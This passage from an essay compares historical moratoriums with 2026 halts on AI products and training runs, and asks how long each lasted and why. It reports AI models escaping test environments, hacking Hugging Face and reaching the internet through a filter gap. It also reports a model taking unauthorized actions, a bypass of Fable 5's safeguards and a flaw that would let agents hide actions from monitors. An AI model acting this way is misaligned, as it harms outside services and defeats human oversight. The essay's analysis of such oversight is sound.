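Spain may be the next country to reverse its nuclear phase-out. It decided in 2019 to close its reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) quotes a representative of a Spanish clean energy association who said in 2024 that the country was following Germany's example. On 29 November 2026, conservative parties that favor nuclear power won the general election. Energy was not the main issue, but the new government will take office while the reactors are still standing, so it can choose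 to keep them, an option Merz did not have.

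## Halts of AI products and training runs, 2020 to 2026

Halts in AI have so far been much smaller than the bans on nuclear plants. Most stopped a single product, one group of customers or one stage of training, and most lasted weeks. An Italian regulator's order kept ChatGPT out of Italy for four weeks in 2023, and the US government restricted two other leading models for eighteen days in June 2026. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused parts of their own training, but outsiders can barely check whether those pauses are real.

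### Two halts on police facial recognition

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for one year. The software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. Civil rights groups had been asking Amazon to stop police use since 2018. Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules, and it exempted organizations that used the software to find missing or trafficked children.

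The next day Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police until a national law governed it. Amazon had limited its halt to one year, but it was also waiting for such a law. Congress did not pass one. In May 2021, Amazon made its halt indefinite by extending it "until further notice", about three weeks before the year was up.

Amazon gave up little, since police departments were a tiny part of its business. Police could also buy similar software from other companies. The moratorium was narrower than many people assumed. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition. Amazon replied that its moratorium covered only police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach.

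California instead passed a law with an expiry date. For three years from 1 January 2020, police in the state could not use facial recognition with body cameras or on their footage. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state Senate in 2022, the ban lapsed on 1 January 2023, and later attempts to restore it failed too. Unlike supporters of the yearly American rider on gene-edited babies, supporters of the ban needed a majority for a separate bill, which police groups opposed.

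The lapse of the state's law changed little at first. Axon, the main American supplier of police body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to put face matching on them. This voluntary halt had no end date. It lasted almost three years longer than the law, until Axon began testing cameras with face matching with police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025.

### The 2023 letter and Italy's block on ChatGPT

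In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Longterm Wiki.

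No major laboratory agreed to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly rejected the letter, saying it missed technical nuances, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). He also said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so for a while the company may have been doing what the letter asked without having agreed to it. Google announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded a new AI company the same year.

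The people who signed the 1974 letter on gene splicing were giving up their own experiments, whereas most signers of the 2023 letter did not conduct large training runs and were asking others to stop. It would also have been hard to tell who was complying, because OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have worked out which new runs would exceed it.

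For reasons unrelated to the letter, Italy's data protection authority announced on 31 March 2023 that OpenAI had to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy, though some Italians got around the block with software that hid their location.

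On 12 April the authority published its conditions and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to this use and ask for corrections, change its stated legal basis, and ask Italian users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a proper age verification system. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after closing it.

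OpenAI could meet all these conditions itself, and it was losing Italian customers until it did. The Italian authority also shortened the halt by accepting a promise of age checks, the hardest condition, in place of the checks themselves. California's ban on new nuclear plants, by contrast, depends on a federal decision that no power company can make.

### The US order against Anthropic's models

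The US government gave less explanation in June 2026, when it targeted two Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic had given it only to selected organizations. Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for the general public. Officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both, according to an unnamed source quoted in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). The source said the officials cited a national security threat without giving details, and that the government had earlier tested Fable 5 and approved its release. By 5:30 pm Anthropic had a letter from the Commerce Department imposing controls.

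The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the two models (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*). Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government was reacting to a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to look for software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had it too. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American organizations on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, ending an eighteen-day halt, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

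The order had no end date, and Anthropic seems not to have known at first what would satisfy the government. It added a safeguard that blocks the technique and sends blocked requests to an older model. It also agreed to work with officials on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Anthropic warned that making any model completely resistant to such techniques was "probably impossible". If the government had insisted on that, Fable 5 might never have come back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

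OpenAI also temporarily limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, at the administration's request rather than under a formal order, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

The Italian and American halts on AI products were easy to verify, because any customer could see whether the product was working. They also left the companies free to train new models in the meantime.

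### OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses of summer 2026

The pauses in training began after an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

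Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected work item by item and restarted what they judged safe. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until smaller runs provided more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Fortune (2026) reported that research and customer products continued.

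OpenAI also halted some work on Astra, an upcoming model. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. It slowed the model's development and told the White House that the release would be delayed, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August a significant share of the work on Astra was still on hold until staff moved it into more secure systems.

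OpenAI thus had several rules for ending its halts in force at once. The two-week pause was over by the time the public heard about it. The security requirements for Astra were specific enough for an engineer to check whether a piece of work met them. The condition for the largest run, "more evidence of alignment", did not specify a test or an amount of evidence. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reports that the company would not say when the slowdown had started or when it would return to its normal pace.

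OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping work in future. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is unusual in the industry, where work normally continues until somebody objects. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

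According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in mid-August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). It did so because of two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Given those dates, the pause was probably still in force or had only just ended when Anthropic made its mid-August argument.

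Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had also committed it to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. The company weakened this commitment in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused and the others did not. Within six months it had paused anyway, without knowing whether its rivals would. At least in this case, the written commitment was a poor guide to what the company would do after an accident.

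### OpenAI's eleven days in September

OpenAI's next pause was broader and had a clearer end. On 20 September a model in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web for information about a particular person. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the model looked for another way to get the answer and found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet. It reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

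OpenAI ended that training run permanently. It then stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defenses to look for others. Its teams of AI agents found many, discovering previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaping from their restricted environments, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

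On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The September pause is the best example so far of a conditional halt on training. While the pause was in force, OpenAI said publicly what had to happen before work resumed, and engineers could meet that condition in days. But a network filter is much easier to fix than a model's tendency to look for gaps in network filters. OpenAI said its training had correctly penalized the model for what it did, yet the model had still done it. The pause ended when OpenAI had better containment, although it was still unclear why the models had behaved as they did. The gain-of-function pause of 2014 ended similarly, with a review process in place but the dispute about the danger unresolved.

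### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced its next halt on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The halt did not follow an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic now required a higher standard of alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) and security than it had at the time. The company mainly wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

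Anthropic's delay is a moratorium with a narrow scope, because for six weeks or more the company is stopping the stage of training that usually takes the most computation. Amodei did not call this a pause in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first and believes it can be built safely. He thinks developers should slow down instead.

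Anthropic itself will decide when the delay ends. If the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, it will extend the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. Amodei did not say how that progress would be measured. The closest precedent is the 60-day pause by flu researchers in 2012, which also had a provisional end date and no outside judge, and which lasted a year. Those researchers needed the goodwill of governments before they could safely restart. Anthropic faces more pressure to end its delay, from competitors and, since it went public in November, from shareholders.

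Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time when American AI companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. The company said the delay had let it move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

The second measure is a waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and said the company might lengthen the wait. He wants a law to require 60 to 90 days.

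The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each new model immediately helps to build the next. Progress can then accelerate, leaving people too little time to study one model before its successor arrives. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

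### Why six weeks may delay AI by only two or three days

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of both measures' effects from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Postponing pretraining for six weeks was estimated to delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly understated the effect. The 14-day rule had a larger estimated effect. If it stayed in force throughout "takeoff", the period when AI increasingly speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

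The difference arises mainly because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff and models can keep improving algorithms, preparing data, running small experiments and post-training existing models. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they learned, so the run may produce a better model than it would have in November (a small overhang). A loss of two or three days in 42 implies that progress slows by only about 5% to 7% during the delay.

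A short waiting period adds up when it applies to every new model, because researchers would otherwise use each model every day. For illustration, suppose a new model would let them work twice as fast as the old one. If they have to keep using the old one for 14 days, they do only as much work as they could have done in seven days with the new one, so they lose a week. Over four such models in a row, they lose four weeks. Full automation of white-collar work comes later than full automation of AI research, so more waiting periods would come before it, which presumably explains why the estimated delay is longer.

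The two estimates also make different assumptions about how long the measures last. The first covers a single postponement that Anthropic has already begun. The second assumes that an experiment the company could drop next month will continue for as long as it matters, since a single 14-day wait could not cause a four-week delay.

The estimates have other weaknesses. They come from a model of events that have not happened, and their range is wide. The AI Futures Project wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so it has some reason to describe company measures as small, although it praised the waiting period and called it useful practice. If Anthropic's competitors do not wait, they may reach the same capabilities first, and the waiting period would then delay AI progress worldwide by less than it delays Anthropic.

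The six-week delay should also be judged by how much it improves security, as well as by how much it slows AI. Anthropic says it wanted time to secure the weights, and doing that work before a stronger model exists could be valuable even if the model arrives almost as soon as it otherwise would. Whether the work was worth the delay depends on how much harder the weights are to steal in January, which nobody outside the company is likely to find out.

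### Whether outsiders can check

On the blog techtrenches.dev, a software developer asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody else saw the original start date in November or will see the day the run begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway.

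There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard its weights against theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even the blogger believes that something was delayed. The prospectus also listed the risk that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Another commenter thought that an employee would probably expose an outright lie. None of this shows how long the delay is or what Anthropic gave up. The company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, about when the postponed run was due to begin.

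The 14-day rule is even harder to check. An outsider would need to know when Anthropic finished training a model, which jobs used it in the following two weeks, and whether each job counted as safety work or capabilities work. Anthropic itself decides how to classify each job, and many tools serve both purposes. A model that finds errors in code can make a system safer or speed up the next training run. The blog points out that Amodei's essay does not say anyone will check compliance with the rule or publish a record of it.

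Monitors can detect a nuclear explosion from its tremor, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a training run has not started. Pretraining and post-training can use the same chips in the same buildings, so a power meter might not show when a company switches from one to the other. An inspector would probably need access to the company's records.

Anthropic has partly allowed this. METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, and Amodei says the company now works with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators might be able to confirm when a run started and whether staff kept to the waiting period. But the company can still limit what they publish, and according to the blog, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

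OpenAI's pauses have the same problem. The company restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In a separate pilot review earlier that year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

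The importance of verifying a halt depends on its purpose. Anthropic can secure its weights before it trains a stronger model whether or not anyone else believes it has paused. But Amodei also hopes that responsible practices will pressure other companies to match them, and a rival deciding whether to delay its own work by six weeks has little reason to rely on a pause it cannot see.

### The National Security Agency's request

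The most recent reported halt concerned cryptography research. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting government communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend this work. Both companies had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

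The NSA apparently asked for less than a full stop. It wanted only tightly defined teams to do AI cryptography research, in close coordination with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarizes a report by the German technology site heise. There is no public sign that the NSA set an end date or a condition for lifting the pause.

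The companies seem to have continued their research. In a joint statement on 5 December they said that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", which AFP took to mean that their tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). Business Today reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* that the companies had restricted internal access to the findings and were withholding their methods from the public. They were also adding safeguards to stop people using their models to develop new attacks on encryption. These measures are closer to the 1940 agreement among physicists to keep their nuclear results secret than to a pause in research.

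## Which design features went with which outcomes

The table compares the main halts covered so far and adds one more, a 2013 order against the genetic testing company 23andMe. It leaves out bans that legislators meant to be permanent from the start, proposals that nobody adopted, and several of the shorter pauses inside AI companies. The lengths of ongoing halts are counted up to early December 2026.

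| Halt | Imposed by | Scope | End rule; default | Who could lift it | Could outsiders check? | Planned; kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | US, Soviet Union, Britain | All nuclear explosions | Date, later none; lapse, later continue | Any of the three, for itself | Not small underground tests | 1 year; 34 months | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Scientists | Some experiments | Hazards assessed; continue | The same scientists | Hardly | No date; 7 months | Resumed under rules |
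| Gene splicing in Cambridge, 1976 | City council | Riskier experiments | Date; lapse | Council | Partly | 3 months; 7 months | Resumed under rules |
| New reactors in California, 1976 | Legislature | New plants | Federal answer on waste; continue | Energy commission or legislature | Yes | No date; 50 years | In force |
| New reactors in New Jersey, 1970s | State law | New plants | Federal waste site; continue | Legislature | Yes | No date; about 50 years | Repealed, condition unmet |
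| US funding of fertilization research, 1980 | Federal rule | Federally funded work | Ethics board review; continue | Officials or Congress | Yes | No date; about 14 years | Officials reopened the question |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Congress, later presidents | US explosive tests | Date, later none; lapse, later continue | President | Except very small tests | 9 months; 34 years | In force |
| Human cloning in the US, 1997 | President | Federal funding, private work by request | None; continue | President or Congress | Funding only | No date; unclear | Congress never passed the planned law |
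| GM crop approvals in the EU, 1998 | Five governments | New approvals | Labeling and tracing rules; continue | The five, or the Commission | Yes | No date; 5.5 years | Resumed under rules |
| GM crops in Switzerland, 2005 | Voters, later parliament | Growing and selling seed | Date; lapse | Parliament | Except gene-edited plants | 5 years; 21 years | In force until 2030 |
| German reactors, 2011 | Government | Oldest reactors | Date; lapse | Government | Yes | 3 months; 3 months | Permanent closure by law |
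| Bird flu research, 2012 | Researchers | One virus | Date; lapse | The same researchers | Hardly | 60 days; 1 year | Resumed as countries set rules |
| 23andMe's health reports, 2013 | FDA | One company's product | FDA authorization; continue | FDA | Yes | No date; 15 months to first release | Released in steps |
| US virus research funding, 2014 | White House | Flu, SARS and MERS viruses | New policy; continue | White House and departments | Partly | No date; 38 months | Resumed under review |
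| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | Scientists' summit | Pregnancies | Safety and consensus; continue | Nobody clearly | Hardly | No date; 3 years until first breach | Broken in China, otherwise widely kept |
| FDA review of embryo editing, 2015 | Congress | Trials in the US | Date; lapse | Congress | Yes | 9 months; almost 11 years | In force |
| Police use of Amazon's Rekognition, 2020 | Amazon | Face comparison in criminal cases | Date, later none; lapse, later continue | Amazon | Partly | 1 year; no end announced | Extended indefinitely |
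| Face recognition on police cameras, California, 2020 | Legislature | Body cameras | Date; lapse | Legislature | Partly | 3 years; 3 years | Lapsed |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Regulator | One product | List of changes; continue | Regulator | Yes | No date; 4 weeks | Resumed after changes |
| US virus research funding, 2025 | White House | Any germ or toxin | New policy and review body; continue | White House and agencies | Partly | No date; over 18 months | Probably in force |
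| Two Anthropic models, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Foreign users, in effect everyone | None stated; continue | Department | Yes | No date; 18 days | Resumed with safeguards |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | OpenAI | Its most capable models | Defenses repaired and tested; continue | OpenAI | Hardly | No date; 11 days | Resumed after repairs |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | Anthropic | One model | January, if satisfied; unclear | Anthropic | Partly | 6 weeks; under way | Under way |

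### Dates and conditions

Nine of these halts, not counting Anthropic's delay, began with an end date. Only California's ban on face recognition with police cameras expired on time and left people free to resume. Germany's nuclear moratorium also ended on time, but the reactors stayed off. The other seven lasted more than twice as long as planned.

An end date was therefore a poor guide to how long a moratorium lasted. Someone had to act to extend a moratorium that had one, but this was much easier for supporters of the embryo editing rider than for supporters of the camera ban.

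Eleven halts had a condition instead, and they lasted from 11 days to 50 years. The short ones had conditions that the people who wanted to restart could meet themselves. OpenAI could repair its own defenses and, in a separate case, make the changes that Italy demanded. 23andMe could carry out the studies that the FDA wanted. The gene-splicing researchers could hold a meeting and write safety rules. In all four cases, at least part of the activity restarted within fifteen months.

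In the other seven cases, someone other than the people under the moratorium had to act before it could end. Virologists could not write federal policy, and power companies could not find a site for the country's nuclear waste. None of these halts ended within eighteen months, and three either lasted more than a decade before anyone lifted or reconsidered them or are still in force after fifty years.

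This is the clearest pattern in the table, but it doesn't prove that the condition caused the difference. People who want a short halt tend to choose a condition that is easy to meet. The gene-splicing researchers and OpenAI also judged for themselves whether they had met their conditions.

### The 23andMe order

23andMe sold a kit that let customers send in saliva and receive reports on their genes. By November 2013 it was advertising reports on 254 diseases and conditions. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) ordered the company to stop marketing the service until the agency had authorized it. FDA officials were especially worried about reports on drug responses and on the BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A false positive for BRCA could lead a healthy woman to have surgery, and a false negative could hide a real danger. A drug-response report could lead a patient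 to change a dose without a doctor.

FDA officials had been advising 23andMe on how to meet the agency's requirements since 2009, in more than 14 meetings and hundreds of emails, but the company had not finished the necessary studies and had started advertising on television. 23andMe says it spent almost two years after the order working with regulators and other experts on a new version. This supports the argument, which members of the President's Council on Bioethics made in 2002, that people have little motive to help with regulation until something blocks their work.

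The FDA then allowed the service back in steps. The company could sell ancestry reports and raw genetic data throughout. On 19 February 2015, the agency authorized a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a serious inherited disorder, and said it planned to exempt similar carrier tests from review, according to ESMO's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Direct to Consumer Genetic Carrier Test*. In April 2017, it allowed reports on the risk of 10 conditions, including late-onset Alzheimer's disease, but still did not allow reports on BRCA, according to Kwon's *FDA OKs Marketing of DTC Genetic Health-Risk Tests*.

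The last two uses the FDA authorized were the ones that had worried officials most. In March 2018 it authorized a report on three BRCA variants, and that October it authorized reports on how the body processes drugs. It required a warning on the drug reports that customers should not use the results to stop or change a medication. The company could not add another 41 BRCA variants until August 2023.

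The permanent rules also vary with risk. According to the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests*, carrier tests need no advance review. A company must get clearance for its first health risk test but can then add most others without further clearance. Tests for cancer risk and for how the body processes drugs always need review.

Releasing the tests in this order let the FDA gain experience with the safer ones while the company earned money from them. This was possible because the service consisted of separate tests that the FDA could judge individually. The arrangement also involved only one company and one regulator, who did not need anyone else's agreement.

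### Scope, legal force and detection

Narrow scope seems to have made halts easier to keep, though not necessarily shorter. The nuclear powers abandoned the 1958 moratorium on all nuclear tests, but the original members of the 1963 treaty, which allowed underground tests, kept to it. Exemptions, such as those for GM research in Switzerland and for private fertility clinics in the United States, may help a halt last because they leave fewer people with a reason to fight it.

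Legally binding halts didn't reliably last longer than voluntary ones either. OpenAI's voluntary pause lasted 11 days, but the United States has refrained from nuclear tests since 1998 without any law requiring it to. Legal halts lasted from 18 days to 50 years. The law did affect who could leave a halt. Under voluntary halts, the Soviet Union could end the 1958 nuclear test moratorium for everybody by resuming its own tests, and He Jiankui could ignore the scientists' summit. A power company in California, however, is legally barred from deciding on its own to start building a reactor.

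There is no sign that anyone cheated on halts that outsiders could easily check, but these halts include some of the shortest and longest in the table. Known breaches are also rare among halts that were hard to check, but this is much weaker evidence of compliance, because a successful secret breach would not be known. He Jiankui's experiment, for example, became public only after the twins had been born.

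### Replacement rules

The activity clearly restarted after eleven of the halts. In nine of them, new rules or safeguards were ready or nearly ready. The exceptions were the nuclear tests of 1961 and California's police cameras. The new rules did not have to settle how dangerous the activity was, as the end of the 2014 pause in virus research funding showed.

When a moratorium expires with nothing ready to replace it, people tend to argue about what to do next. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* predicted that at the end of a six-month AI pause, some people would want to extend it, others to lift it, and others to try a new framework. Bird flu researchers faced much the same problem when their moratorium's 60 days ran out in 2012, and the Swiss parliament has faced it repeatedly.

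Having rules ready probably helps end a halt, but it can also be a sign that the people in charge already want to end it. Switzerland had no rules for growing GM crops alongside conventional ones in 2021, partly because parliament had deleted its own instruction to write them. In the EU and in the 2014 funding pause, adopting rules was the condition for restarting, so the two were bound to coincide.

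### Research on laws that expire

Most of the dated halts in the table outlasted their first end date, but temporary laws in general, which end on a set date under a sunset clause, may not. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, contrary to what scholars commonly assumed. Many temporary laws presumably deal with a passing need, so nobody minds when they end. Still, his result is a reason not to assume that the famous moratoriums are typical.

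Renewal depends partly on who gains from it. Underhill and Ayres (2022) point out in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that people who benefit from a temporary law, or come to rely on it, are likely to join the effort to keep it. They contrast the many American tax cuts that Congress has renewed with the ban on assault weapons, which supporters failed to reinstate after it expired. The Swiss moratorium resembles those tax cuts because farmers value the GM-free label. California's camera ban had no comparable group with money at stake.

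An end date may also make a moratorium more likely to become law. Underhill and Ayres cite an analysis by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, in which 13% of bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. The two groups of bills may have differed in other ways, so Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults to judge proposed laws with and without sunset clauses. The clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The laws concerned drug overdoses and health insurance, so the result may not carry over to technology.

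Underhill and Ayres also describe a conditional sunset, under which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it works. None of the halts in the table had such a rule. Most of the conditions for ending them instead required someone to show that the activity could safely resume. The closest proposal was the bioethics commission's 1997 plan for a cloning ban with a report due before it expired, but the report would not have determined whether the ban continued.

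Laws without an end date can last a very long time. *How long do policy changes matter* summarizes a study of more than 800 US state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. Because the votes were close, the two groups should have been similar at the start. A century later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in place, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones, many of which had passed later.

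The best-fitting explanation for the policies' persistence was that people stopped paying attention after the vote. Policies that could be expected to attract more interest later were somewhat less persistent. He found no evidence that the policies had built up their own support, or that people had changed their minds about them, as status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) might lead them to do.

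If inattention is the main cause, the best argument for an end date is that it prompts people to look at the subject again, but this only works if they actually reconsider it. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that sunset laws work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is "an active choice, not an automatic habit". According to Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the underlying research covers US states from 1963 to 2022. It concerns government efficiency, but the point also applies to the embryo editing rider, which Congress usually renews without much debate.

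### Barnett's two groups

Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* sorts moratoriums into those that were quickly lifted and those that governments later made into indefinite bans. Of the 22 halts in the table, not counting Anthropic's delay, six ended within about a year, Germany's led directly to a permanent legal ban, and the other fifteen fit neither group well. Including the 2014 virus funding pause in the first group would require stretching "quickly" to 38 months, and even then about half don't fit.

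Many of the halts that don't fit were temporary on paper but continued because someone kept renewing them or because nobody met the condition for lifting them. Others broke down, lapsed after several years or ended in stages. Barnett counted the 23andMe order among the quickly lifted moratoriums. That is fair for the Bloom syndrome test, but the BRCA report took more than four years.

Sorting moratoriums into two groups also hides cases where only part of the activity resumed. Barnett counts the gene splicing pause as lifted, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the rules that followed the pause as evidence that scientists will voluntarily accept prohibitions.

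There is better evidence for Barnett's broader worry, that a halt presented as temporary can last far longer than its supporters say, than for his classification. The table can't be used to estimate reliably how often this happens, because its cases are not a random sample.

### Forgotten cases and rival explanations

People remember dramatic halts better than quiet ones. Louisiana's ban on human cloning expired in 2003 with no visible effect, and few histories of moratoriums would mention it. If many other halts lapsed like this, people who judge by the famous cases will overestimate how long moratoriums usually last.

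Matthijs Maas warns of a different bias in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on decisions to hold back indefinitely from developing or using a technology, which he calls technological restraint. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

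Maas argues that such cases are easy to overlook because histories mention technologies that nobody built only in passing. People also tend to assume afterward that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when the real reason may have been a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between officials. He concludes that restraint is more common than it seems. This is probably right, but many of his examples were costly projects that somebody cancelled, so they are weak evidence of whether a declared moratorium can hold back a technology that many people want. He acknowledges that several features that aided restraint, such as public aversion and the lack of profitable uses during development, are weaker or absent in AI.

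A small and uneven set of cases can still be useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that such comparisons can help even when the technologies differ, for instance by showing which policies are unlikely to work. A few cases are enough to show that a moratorium can continue past its original end date, but too few to estimate how likely an extension is.

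Demand explains how long the moratoriums lasted about as well as any design feature does, which is the biggest difficulty in linking design to outcomes. The shortest halts mostly stopped things that many people wanted back, such as ChatGPT and gene splicing. Many of the longest covered things that few people were asking for, including GM crops in Switzerland and, for decades, new American reactors. New Jersey's reactor rule is especially informative because it stayed the same for about fifty years, and the state repealed it only after energy prices had risen sharply.

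Moral objection may also explain why some halts have lasted, but it is hard to separate from weak demand. Many people think it is wrong to clone children or edit their genes, and few people want to do it, so either could explain why those halts have lasted. But moral objection cannot explain the length of the American moratorium on nuclear tests, which presidents have kept mainly because the weapons laboratories saw no need for more tests.

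Demand might even explain the pattern in the conditions, since all four halts that people could end by their own efforts blocked something they were eager to resume. The virus funding pauses are the best cases for separating the effect of demand from the effect of the condition. The researchers wanted to restart, but both times they waited a long time for officials to write a policy. This is some evidence that the condition itself matters, although neither pause affected enough projects to put much pressure on a government.

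## What pauses cost and whether lost progress is recovered

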